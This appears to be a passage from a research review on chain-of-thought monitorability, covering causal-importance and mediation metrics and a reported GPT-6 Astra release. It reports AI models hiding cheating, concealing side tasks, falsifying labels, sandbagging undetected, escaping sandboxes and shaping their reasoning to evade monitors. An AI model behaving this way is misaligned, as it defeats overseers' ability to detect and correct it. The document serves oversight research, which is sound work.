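The HarmBench monitor read the request and the beginning of the reasoning, then predicted whether the final answer would be unsafe. Before training, 69% of the partial chains that preceded a safe answer contained a plan to comply with the harmful request, and these plans caused 93% of the monitor's false alarms. After training, 24% of such chains contained a plan to comply, and the false-alarm rate fell from 54% to 24%. Together with the balanced accuracy, these rates imply that the monitor caught roughly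 81% of unsafe answers both before and after training, so it improved because the reasoning was misleading less often.

Causal importance doesn't register this kind of improvement because it measures whether the text affects the answer, not whether a reader can learn the relevant fact from it, which is what detection measures. If a model always refuses one request and always complies with another, whatever it writes first, cutting its reasoning short never changes the outcome, so its CIR is zero. A monitor can predict every outcome if the model writes "I will refuse" before refusing and "I will comply" before complying. If it writes "I will comply" both times, the text is useless to a monitor, yet CIR is zero in both cases. A model that depended entirely on notes in a private code could have a high CIR even though no monitor could decode them.

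Reasoning can become more faithful without gaining influence if it describes more accurately a decision the model has already made. Anwar and colleagues credit this point to a 2026 meta-evaluation by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, and they measured agreement because of it. Agreement was also associated with detection within the trained MBPP models. The monitor caught 65 of the 88 cheating programs that matched their reasoning, but only 6 of the 56 that did not.

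In the HarmBench result, CIR tracks only whether the answer is unsafe, so it ignores any effect of the reasoning on the rest of the answer, which the training reward does count. The monitor also saw the request, and the trained model may have become easier to predict from the request alone. The large drop in misleading plans suggests that the reasoning text contributed, but a comparison with a monitor that can't see the reasoning would help test this.

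A low CIR also doesn't mean that reasoning can't affect the output. On MBPP, the starting model scored only 0.022, and 12% of its programs were correct. When Anwar and colleagues gave it reasoning written by the trained model, 47.6% were correct. The low score reflected that the starting model ignored the reasoning it usually wrote, and didn't measure how it would respond to better reasoning.

### Separate evidence for separate claims

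The HarmBench result is consistent with the argument by Li and colleagues that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or the reverse. They propose that evaluators break each claim about oversight into links, one from the model's computation to its reasoning, one from the reasoning to the answer, and one from the text to the monitor's verdict. Evaluators then mark each link as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is justified only if the evidence supports every link it needs, and conditional if it relies on an assumed link.

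Li and colleagues apply this to an imaginary university that audits a tutoring assistant for deference to authority, using their experiment with expert endorsements. The monitor made no errors in that experiment, so the university may use it to flag swayed answers in similar cases. The university may not tell students that the reasoning shows how the assistant reached its answer, because no experiment established this.

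On HarmBench, the same approach would let a developer use the monitor to warn of unsafe answers to similar requests. It would not justify claiming that blocking a bad plan in the reasoning would prevent the unsafe answer, because the reasoning had little measured effect on safety. CIR tests only the link from reasoning to answer, so even a high value would not show whether the text describes the model's computation.

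The other half of the argument is that a monitor can fail even when the model depends on its reasoning. Bürger and colleagues found such cases in multiple-choice questions with hints. On some questions, two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B, gave the hinted answer only when they could reason first, but their monitorability scores on those questions were below 1. Models choosing an answer first and justifying it afterwards therefore can't explain all the monitor's misses. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) likewise treats readable, faithful reasoning as useful for oversight only if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour.

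The properties can still be related. They improved together on MBPP and in customer support, where the same training caused both improvements, and Li and colleagues do not claim that they are independent. Their failure to find a compact mechanism is weak evidence and hard to interpret because of the ratio they used in the search. It measures the fraction of the hint's effect on the answer's logits that disappears when they copy in activations from a run without the hint. They clipped it to between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that its denominator varied between cases and sometimes changed sign.

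Their monitor's failure on security code may not last either. A jury with models from three companies was 71% accurate at judging whether DeepSeek-14B's analyses were fully correct, while always guessing the more common label would have been 53% accurate. Li and colleagues argue that evaluators would still need separate evidence, and that agreement with human labels will no longer be enough to validate monitors once they surpass human experts. Evaluators will then need other checks, such as running a reported exploit to see whether it works.

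### The case for causal importance

A developer whose goal is detection still has reason to measure causal importance, because it may affect how a model's reasoning changes under later training. If a model needs its reasoning to reach a good answer, changing that reasoning may lower its accuracy. Training can shorten or distort reasoning the model doesn't need, or replace it with something reassuring, with little loss of accuracy. Two models with the same recall today could therefore respond very differently to the next round of training.

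Several findings fit this argument. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers, and causal importance fell on 19 of them. On the tasks where both causal importance and sufficiency ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better, so training could have removed the reasoning text entirely without losing accuracy. The MBPP model that had learned to hide its cheating also had a very low CIR, although that doesn't show low causal importance made the hiding easier.

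The protection would be partial at best, because training for good answers preserves the reasoning the model needs to reach them, which may not include what a monitor needs. In the earlier example of the coin on a sea of mercury, the model used a false physical argument to reach the hinted answer, but it did not need to mention the professor. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model depends on its reasoning from whether wrong reasoning constrains what it writes next. A model could depend on its reasoning for hard problems and still ignore a false step that it detects, so a single measure of causal weight might not predict how easily training could change the text.

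Anwar and colleagues leave open how well their gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion, so the HarmBench result is a natural place to test the argument. Researchers could take several models with similar recall but different causal importance and train them all to evade the same monitor. If causal importance protects monitorability, recall should fall less for the models with more causal importance, or those models should lose more accuracy as it falls.

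## What OpenAI reported when it released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and said that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it over the following days. It had already found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it published the evidence the same day in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes the model's safety tests. The system card therefore shows what OpenAI knew about Astra's monitorability when it decided to release the model, and how much that knowledge affected the decision.

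### What the monitors could see

In OpenAI's tests, Astra works on a task, and a monitor then answers a question about its behaviour. In some tests, something is added to the prompt, such as a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether it influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify which steps the model took on a problem with few valid solutions, or whether its output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task. GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor, so it read its own model's reasoning in one half of the comparison and Astra's in the other, which may have favoured Sol slightly.

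OpenAI gave the monitor three different views of each run:

- Reasoning only: the prompt and the chain of thought.
- Actions only: the prompt, the tool calls and the final output.
- Full context: all of these together, which is also what OpenAI's monitors see in ordinary use.

OpenAI says it measures the monitor's recall for each view, but it summarises the results under ordinary conditions as g-mean², which combines recall with false alarms. It plots these scores as curves and describes their direction in the text without giving values. Astra scored lower than Sol with the reasoning-only monitor at most lengths of reasoning, and significantly lower with the full-context monitor at most output lengths. It scored higher than Sol with the actions-only monitor.

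A single pooled score could have hidden all of this. In an invented example, Sol scores 0.80 on reasoning, 0.50 on actions and 0.90 on full context, while Astra scores 0.70, 0.65 and 0.85. Both average 0.73. A developer who saw only the average would conclude that nothing had changed, even though the reasoning had become less informative and the company's main monitor less effective.

The rise in the actions-only score is good news, but the score started low. When OpenAI introduced these tests in 2025, it found that monitoring actions and outputs alone did far worse than monitoring the reasoning, and the Astra results follow the same pattern. OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal many highly destructive acts. Actions reveal much less about whether a model is deliberately underperforming, because a poor result may also be a genuine failure.

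### Shorter reasoning as part of the cause

Astra writes less reasoning than Sol, and it more often writes none or almost none before it acts. Monitorability generally rises with the length of the reasoning, so OpenAI compared the two models both at the same effort setting, where each writes as much as it normally would, and at the same length of reasoning.

At medium effort, Astra scored lower in almost every test environment. The gap was smaller when reasoning of equal length was compared, and in several environments it largely closed once the reasoning was long enough. OpenAI concluded that most of the drop occurred because shorter reasoning omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needs.

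The comparison at equal effort better reflects the risk of releasing the model, because monitors have to work with whatever it writes. The comparison at equal length is more useful for choosing a remedy. If shorter reasoning causes the loss, OpenAI could make the model reason for longer and pay for the extra computation. If the gap persists at equal length, longer reasoning will not be enough.

Length is a mediator here, as the chain of thought is in the hint experiments. The gap at equal length resembles a direct effect of changing the model, and the rest of the gap at equal effort passes through length. Dividing that remainder by the gap at equal effort would give the share of the loss due to shorter reasoning. If the gap were 0.30 at equal effort and 0.10 at equal length, the share would be 67%. But if another environment had a gap of 0.02 at equal effort and Astra were 0.06 ahead at equal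 length, the share would be 400%. OpenAI avoided this problem by publishing both comparisons and no share.

### Where the losses were

OpenAI also plotted the scores for each environment and read some of the runs to find out why the scores differed. The table lists the environments OpenAI discusses.

| Environment | Astra's score from reasoning only | Astra's score from actions only |
|---|---|---|
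| Health queries with a patient's opinion | Lower, even when the reasoning is long | Higher, because more answers cite the opinion |
| Destructive actions | Lower, even when the reasoning is long | Not singled out |
| Health queries with missing evidence | Lower, mainly because the reasoning is shorter | Not singled out |
| ShadeArena (a harmful side task) | Lower, mainly because the reasoning is shorter | Higher at high effort, because Astra hid the side task less well |
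| Impossible coding tasks | Lower when the reasoning is short, slightly higher when it is long | Higher, because the monitor raised false alarms on Sol |
| Consent before acting | Slightly higher, but from few cases | Higher at medium effort, because the monitor missed two of Sol's cases |
| Science questions with an encoded hint | Not singled out | Higher, because more answers cite the hint |

The queries with a patient's opinion show why a developer needs both columns. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it, much like the false physics in the example of the coin on a sea of mercury. But Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. The model would therefore seem to have become less open about the influence if a developer read only its reasoning, and more open if they read only its answers.

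The right-hand column also shows that some of the gains mean little. OpenAI counts as clear improvements only the two rows where the answers cite the added information. In ShadeArena, Astra was as inclined as Sol to conceal the side task but was worse at it. On the coding and consent tasks, the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. A g-mean² can rise for any of these reasons, and OpenAI could tell them apart only by separating recall from false alarms and reading individual runs.

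Losses on destructive actions matter more than losses on most other tasks, but an average over environments weights them equally. A monitor may not need the reasoning to flag an obviously destructive action, but a developer would want to see the actions-only recall for the destructive-actions environment before relying on that.

### Why OpenAI released the model

OpenAI's justification was that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning more likely to respect safety and security restrictions. It regards alignment as the main protection against harm and monitoring as an additional layer. The company also said in its *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) that it had extended monitoring to all external uses in which Astra operates tools.

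The most relevant evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol is a simulation of OpenAI's internal use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks, had each of the two models write the next turn, and ran its misalignment monitor on the results. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns as serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, and 73 of Sol's. Astra therefore had 53% fewer flags, or about 630 per million tasks instead of 1,350, and the difference is too large to be chance.

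But these are counts of flags, which depend on the monitor's recall as well as on the model's behaviour. If Astra is harder to monitor, some of the reduction may come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. Ignoring false alarms, the two models would have misbehaved equally often if recall had been 90% for Sol and 42% for Astra, because 73/0.90 and 34/0.42 are both about 81. If recall had fallen only from 90% to 70%, the true reduction would be 40%.

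A fall to 42% seems unlikely, because the serious cases OpenAI describes involve visible actions, such as changing a safeguard on software deployment, and monitors of actions did well on Astra. However, readers cannot calculate the correction from the published g-mean² scores. The recall of the simulation's monitor on actions this severe would have been more useful to the release decision than another aggregate score.

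OpenAI also checked whether Astra behaved better because it knew it was being tested. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but the check relies on the chain of thought, and a model that writes less may also leave out more of its suspicions about being tested.

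Outside testers gave OpenAI mixed evidence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo cautioned that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testers had only three days and the model often remarked that it was being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to be available by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

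OpenAI added that its worrying findings came largely from adversarial tests, in which it pushed Astra to avoid detection and Astra succeeded more often than Sol. That is a reason to expect fewer problems in ordinary use, where Astra has no such instruction. But this caveat doesn't apply to the results in the table, which came from tests where nobody tried to make Astra harder to monitor.

### A limit without a number

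OpenAI promised not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. It did not state the limit or say which score it would apply to, but said it would share more in the coming months.

The same document sets numerical thresholds for other risks. On one test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the threshold is 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. Astra scored 56%. It exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests of this kind, so OpenAI applied stronger safeguards for biology. These thresholds are only indicative, but they let readers see in advance which results would change the company's decision. There was no comparable threshold for monitorability, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how close Astra came to being held back.

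A numerical limit would be hard to choose. A limit on the reasoning-only score at medium effort could have blocked Astra, while a limit on the actions-only score would have let it through with a better result than Sol. A limit on scores compared at equal reasoning length would have ignored most of the effect of shorter reasoning. The number would mean little until OpenAI specified the monitor, environments and effort setting it covers.

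### Pachocki's warning and the critics

*An Alien Mind*, published by OpenAI's chief scientist three days after the release, calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet for checking whether alignment training works (Pachocki, 2026). The idea was to reward a model for its results but never for its reasoning, so that training gives it no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Reasoning now mixes with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out.

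Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general. He wants companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until such standards exist. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

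Pachocki's essay raises a doubt about OpenAI's case for the release, which treated alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. He agrees that Astra is significantly better aligned than Sol, but says that the ability to verify alignment is arguably even more important than the techniques for producing it, because there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise. If he is right, better alignment scores can't fully compensate for weaker monitoring, since monitoring is one way to check whether a model is as well aligned outside the tests as in them.

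Critics had already objected to the release. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports safety researchers' concern that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. She notes that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the EU's code of practice, developers file this information with the European AI Office. OpenAI did report monitorability, so the dispute is less about disclosure than about what a company should have to do when the result is bad.

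In November, *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argued on legal and political grounds that AI systems must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. On its principle, a more capable and better-behaved model would still be a step backwards if investigators could no longer establish what it had done and why.

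### Two proxies for monitorability

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes again. It used two proxies, which measure abilities that could weaken monitoring: what a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can shape its chain of thought on request (controllability).

Evaluators can measure both abilities in any model, whereas recall is hard to measure in a model that rarely misbehaves. But measuring whether a model can leave something out of its reasoning does not show how often it does so in use. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect.

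Evaluators test controllability by giving the model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the system card compares models at similar lengths. Between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. AISI ran its own test and found 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

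Astra's rate was about 45 percentage points higher than Sol's in both tests. That is a 3.8-fold increase in OpenAI's test and a 1.9-fold increase in AISI's, while the odds ratios are about 8 and 14. Depending on the measure, the same four percentages can therefore show an increase that is about equal in both tests, larger in OpenAI's, or larger in AISI's.

The November study links each proxy to different parts of model development. Models that predicted text better after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, could do more without a written chain of thought. The study measured prediction by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Some changes in architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability.

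In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that models struggled to control their reasoning and that additional training made them worse at it. Astra's ability to control its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, which partly reverses that finding. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released the model, but it was fairly confident that it had not rewarded or penalised the reasoning directly to any significant extent.

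OpenAI concluded from the two trends together that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In a reply, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous researcher draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and asks every leading company to publish this relationship for its own models. A developer can forecast perplexity before a large training run, so it could use the relationship to estimate how much the next model will be able to do without written reasoning for a monitor to read.

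### The AI Security Institute's report

In December, AISI published its own account of these trends, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on tests the institute ran on new models before their release. It finds that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

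One of their measures is a time horizon without chain of thought. Evaluators ask a model to answer mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, then find the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. They express that difficulty as the time a strong student would need. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that Astra's horizon was about 40 minutes, while no earlier model the institute tested had exceeded about six minutes. AISI's figures at Astra's release were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol.

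Either pair of figures implies much faster growth than before. Ward, Gould and Woodruff had found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that such horizons doubled roughly every year. At that rate, going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would take about three years. The size of the jump is uncertain. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a broader set of tasks, puts Astra's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Astra solved nearly everything in that set, which left few failures for estimating the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

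The institute also tracks controllability. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Models in the test are explicitly told to leave the content out, and the report has no figure for how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

A third measure is how often a model breaks out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can do, without alerting a monitor that sees only its actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did this in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% leaves out runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs across all sandboxes. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there. The 45%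 is the better guide to how well the monitor copes with a model that tries to escape, because the 16% also depends on how often the model was willing to try. Neither figure shows how often escapes would happen in real use, because the institute told the model to attempt them and tested a version with its safeguards switched off.

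## Ratios, absolute effects and other summaries compared

Most of the scores discussed so far become unreliable when their denominator is small. The table shows when that happens and how the error could affect a release decision. "Towards release" means the error makes the model or its monitor look safer than it is.

| Score | Numerator | Denominator | The denominator is small when | Effect on the decision |
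|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion mediated | Indirect effect | Total effect | The hint barely changes the answer, or two paths cancel | Either way, because the share can take almost any value |
| MonitorBench score | Fraction of hinted answers flagged | Attributable share | The hint adds few answers to a high base rate | Towards release, because a few flags earn full marks |
| Normalized Logit Difference Decay | Confidence lost when a step is corrupted | Confidence with clean reasoning | The model is unsure of its answer | Either way, because small changes in confidence look large |
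| CoT Mediation Index | Extra damage from overwriting the reasoning | Damage from both tests added together | Neither test affects the answer much | Towards release, because a negligible effect can score 1 |
| Normalized Simulatability Gain | Gain in a predictor's accuracy | Room for improvement | The model is easy to predict without its reasoning | Either way, because a one-point gain or loss looks large |
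| Monitorability recovered by retraining | Grade regained | Grade lost earlier | The model had lost very little | Towards release, because a tiny repair looks nearly complete |
| Recall, and therefore g-mean² | Harmful runs flagged | All harmful runs | The model rarely misbehaves | Either way, because a few cases decide the score |
| Reduction in serious flags from Sol to Astra | Drop in flags | Flags on Sol | The older model rarely gets flagged | Towards release, if the monitor misses more of the newer model's misbehaviour |

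Several of these denominators shrink when a hint has little effect, when a model is easy to predict or when it rarely misbehaves. These are mostly signs of a well-behaved model, so the scores can be least reliable for the models a developer would most want to release.

More data would help in only some of these cases. More rollouts make a small total effect easier to measure, and more harmful runs make recall easier to measure. But when two paths cancel out, or a weak hint gives the monitor something easy to detect, the score misleads even without sampling error. In the comparison of Astra with Sol, the numerator is the doubtful figure, because the monitor may have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour.

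### Three invented models

Suppose an evaluator tests three models with hints and finds no interaction between the prompt and the reasoning. With about 2,000 rollouts per condition, each effect has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so its 95% interval is about ±0.03.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | 0.002 (−0.028 to 0.032) | 0.30 (0.27 to 0.33) |
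| Indirect effect | 0.54 (0.51 to 0.57) | 0.018 (−0.012 to 0.048) | −0.28 (−0.31 to −0.25) |
| Total effect | 0.60 (0.57 to 0.63) | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| Proportion mediated | 90% | 90% | −1,400% |
| Share of summed absolute effects | 90% | 90% | 48% |
| Ratio shown only for a clear total and matching signs | 90% | Not shown | Not shown |

The proportion mediated is the same for A and B, but the influence that bypasses the reasoning is much larger in A. If each model wrote its reasoning without the hint and saw the hint only when answering, the hint would add 60 hinted answers per 1,000 runs in A, 2 in B and 300 in C. A developer who relies on reading the reasoning should worry most about C.

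The effects and their intervals show this directly, along with how little the evaluator knows about B, whose direct effect could be zero or as high as 32 answers per 1,000. But three effects don't give a single ranking, so the developer has to decide which one matters. If the developer plans to hide hints while the model writes its reasoning, the indirect effect matters. It predicts that hiding them would remove 540 of A's 600 extra hinted answers and 18 of B's 20, but add 280 in C, because C's reasoning currently argues against the hint.

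The share of summed absolute effects ignores the signs:

share = |NIE| / (|NDE| + |NIE|).

This share always lies between 0 and 100%, and its denominator doesn't approach zero when the direct and indirect effects cancel. For C it is 0.28 / 0.58, or 48%. But a model with a direct effect of +0.30 and an indirect effect of +0.28 would also score 48%, although its reasoning adds to the hint's direct effect instead of offsetting it. The share is also unstable when both effects are small. If B's measured direct effect were one standard error higher, at 0.017, its share would fall from 90% to 51%.

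A ratio of averages is steadier than an average of ratios, but it can hide differences between questions. Suppose A, B and C were equally large groups of questions for a single model. The average of their shares would be −407%. Dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect would give 43%, a plausible figure that describes none of the three groups. A ratio of averages can also still be extreme. If C's effects are already averages over many questions, its share of −1,400% is a ratio of averages.

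The last row of the table shows a ratio only if the total effect is at least four standard errors above zero and the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. A passes easily, B fails because its total effect is too uncertain, and C fails because its effects have opposite signs. This rule protects against noise but doesn't show how large the effects are. With about 13,000 rollouts per condition and a base rate of 20%, B's total effect would reach four standard errors. The evaluator could then publish 90% for both A and B, which would again hide the thirtyfold difference between their effects.

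The sign condition also needs some allowance for sampling error. Even with 13,000 rollouts, B's direct effect of 0.002 would have a standard error of about 0.005, so the estimate would be negative roughly a third of the time. A strict rule would then exclude B as if its two paths opposed each other. C, which has the largest direct effect, would fail however much data the evaluator collected, so a reader who saw only the published ratios would never learn about it.

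Matching signs do not guarantee an accurate proportion either. *LiMA* (Lepik, Auwerx and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far proteins and other molecules carry the effects of risk factors on disease, and states the same condition for calculating the proportion. In its standard simulations, the intervals from three estimation methods contained the true proportion only 38%, 18% and 63% of the time. One cause is that researchers often measure the molecules in much smaller samples than the risk factors. An evaluator who copies the exact reasoning from one prompt to another avoids that particular problem.

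### A share built from absolute values

Taking absolute values helps only if the evaluator does so before adding the effects. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, considers AI agents whose decisions come from a series of model calls, document searches and tool calls. Someone refused credit by such an agent may want to know which step was responsible. Mahale planned to use the share of each step's influence that passed through later steps, computed as

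|indirect effect| / |total effect|.

This denominator can still approach zero when the direct and indirect effects cancel, and the formula gives 1,400% for model C. In Mahale's worked example, a step has a direct effect of −0.10 and an indirect effect of +0.40, so the total is +0.30 and the score is 133%. A step that acts only through later steps scores 100%, so it ranks below Mahale's step, whose effects partly cancel. Dividing by the sum of the absolute effects would give Mahale's step a score of 80%.

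Opposing effects are plausible in such agents. For example, a retrieved document may support approving a loan but also cause a later checking step to raise a warning. Mahale had committed to the flawed measure in a pre-registration, a public plan written before data collection, but found the problem before collecting any data.

Under the revised rule, a step gets a share only if its direct effect has the same sign as its total effect and is no larger. Mahale rejects capping 133% at 100% because that would make an opposing step look like a pure mediator. Steps with almost no total effect also get no share. An earlier version of the code gave them a share of zero, which implied that all their influence was direct when they had none. In a trial on synthetic data, the rule excluded 80 of 240 steps, all because they had no effect, and a rank correlation based on the shares rose from 0.698 to 0.855.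 Mahale therefore requires anyone who publishes such a ratio to record the signed effects and say how many cases the rule excluded.

Another of Mahale's examples shows why the total effect isn't enough by itself. A document search influences a decision directly and through a tool call, with equal weight on each path. The tool call normally follows the search result but does the opposite one time in ten. In those cases the two paths cancel exactly, so the search has a total effect of zero even though its direct effect is 0.25 in size.

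### Summaries for monitors

The direct effect does not count the cases a monitor would miss, so a developer needs separate figures for detection.

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is a good starting point. Many monitors give each run a suspicion score, and the developer chooses the score above which a person reviews the run. If a model completes 100,000 runs a day and reviewers can read 1,000 false alarms a day, the false-alarm rate can't exceed about 1%. Comparing monitors at that rate shows how many harmful runs each would catch with the staff available. G-mean² doesn't show this.

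Recall does not measure how often the model misbehaves. A developer who also has an estimate of the misbehaviour rate can calculate the expected number of missed incidents in each environment and add them up.

Suppose a company compares an older and a newer model, each watched by a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate. All figures are invented.

| Environment | Runs | Harmful runs, older | Recall, older | Missed, older | Harmful runs, newer | Recall, newer | Missed, newer |
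|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding help | 900,000 | 900 | 90% | 90 | 360 | 85% | 54 |
| Research | 90,000 | 90 | 80% | 18 | 36 | 75% | 9 |
| Server administration | 10,000 | 20 | 90% | 2 | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,010 | 89% | 110 | 416 | 82% | 75 |

The newer model has worse recall in every environment. It is better on expected missed incidents, 75 instead of 110, because it misbehaves less often. It is much worse when judged by its worst environment, because the lowest recall falls from 80% to 40% and the company would miss six times as many incidents on its servers.

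The company can choose between the models only by judging how much harm each kind of missed incident does. The newer model misses ten more server incidents than the older one but 45 fewer incidents of other kinds, so the older model is preferable only if a missed server incident does more than 4.5 times as much harm as any other.

Astra's results show why a developer should look at the worst environment separately. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy storage system, and a monitor with full context caught every successful attack. In another, it told Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and the first stage of its production monitor caught almost none of the underperformance by either model. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a specialised monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate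 mistakes but nearly all of Sol's. An average over these tests would hide that OpenAI reliably detected Astra's attacks but rarely its underperformance.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the system card, argues that even in ordinary tests, monitorability fell mainly where a model might have reason to hide its thinking, such as in destructive actions and health queries. This is a post hoc reading of the results, and OpenAI attributes much of the decline to shorter reasoning. Whatever the cause, averaging in tests that changed little understates the losses in the tests that changed most.

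Recall in the worst environment is a noisy summary, though. Suppose a monitor has a true recall of 80% in all ten environments, and each contains 20 harmful runs. The lowest measured recall will average about 66% by chance alone. Adding more environments would lower it further, so a developer who tests thoroughly could appear to have a worse monitor than one who tests little. Reporting the number of harmful runs and an interval for each environment helps readers recognise this. The developer can also repeat the test in the lowest-scoring environment with new runs, since a result that was low by chance will usually rise.

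### The case for ratios

Absolute effects depend on the strength of the hint, which the evaluator chooses. Each effect in model A is 30 times as large as in model B, so A and B could be the same model, tested once with a strong hint and once with a weak one. Someone who looked only at B's direct effect of 0.002 might conclude that the model's reasoning is safe to rely on. From the 90% share, they could correctly infer that a hint 30 times as strong would raise the direct effect to 0.06.

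In a linear model without interaction, the hint's strength multiplies the direct and indirect effects equally, so it cancels exactly when the share is computed. The share can therefore describe how the hint's influence splits between the direct and indirect paths, even when the size of that influence is arbitrary.

This result does not hold when there is an interaction. A stronger hint can then make the reasoning look less important by one version of the share and more important by the other. In the example that opened the discussion of mediation, the direct and indirect effects were both 0.10 and the interaction was 0.40. Suppose that the two effects grow in proportion to the hint's strength and the interaction grows with its square. As the hint goes from one-tenth of its original strength to full strength, the indirect effect falls from 42% to 17% of the total, while one minus the direct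 fraction rises from 58% to 83%.

The share can also change because probabilities can't exceed 1. Suppose the hinted answer starts at a probability of 10%, and the direct path and the path through the reasoning each add the same amount to its log-odds. The reasoning's share is then 50% in log-odds, however strong the hint is. Measured in probabilities, as one minus the direct fraction, the share is 62% when each path adds 1, 54% when each adds 2 and 33% when each adds 3. In the last case, the direct path alone raises the probability to 69%, which leaves less room for the reasoning to raise it further.

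Published experiments offer little direct evidence on whether real shares stay constant as hint strength changes, because they tend to vary the kind of hint instead. The kind of hint clearly matters. In Zaman and Srivastava's tests, metadata and black squares shifted the balance between the two paths in opposite directions, so a share measured with one would be a poor guide to the other.

Simpler fractions, such as how often the reasoning acknowledges a hint, can also mislead. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports rates from 35.5% to 79.4% for five kinds of hint, with the lowest rates for hints that apply social pressure. The rates also depended on the judge. For hints that appeal to a user's opinion, a Claude Sonnet model classified 53.9% of cases as acknowledging the hint, while an automated pipeline classified 97.3% that way. These hints therefore ranked second lowest with the Sonnet judge and highest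 with the pipeline.

The same preference can be easier or harder to detect depending on how it reaches the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) keeps the preference fixed but varies how explicitly the prompt states it and where it appears, such as in a user's message or a tool's output. This comes closer to testing the effect of cue strength, though a more explicit cue may also be easier for the model to write about. The paper's review of earlier work describes one study in which a monitor caught 60% to 94% of the changes caused by an explicit cue. In another study, which used implicit preferences, certain system prompts lowered detection from 16% to 5% while the cue still influenced the model.

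An evaluator could test the effect of a hint's strength directly by attributing the same suggestion, on the same questions, to a student, a professor and a panel of professors. Plotting the indirect effect against the direct effect would give one point for each version. If the share is constant, the points lie on a straight line through the origin. The points for models A and B both lie on a line with a slope of 9, which corresponds to a share of 9/10. If the points curve or the line misses the origin, no single share describes the model. The plot involves no division, so a weak hint produces a point near the origin instead of an extreme percentage.

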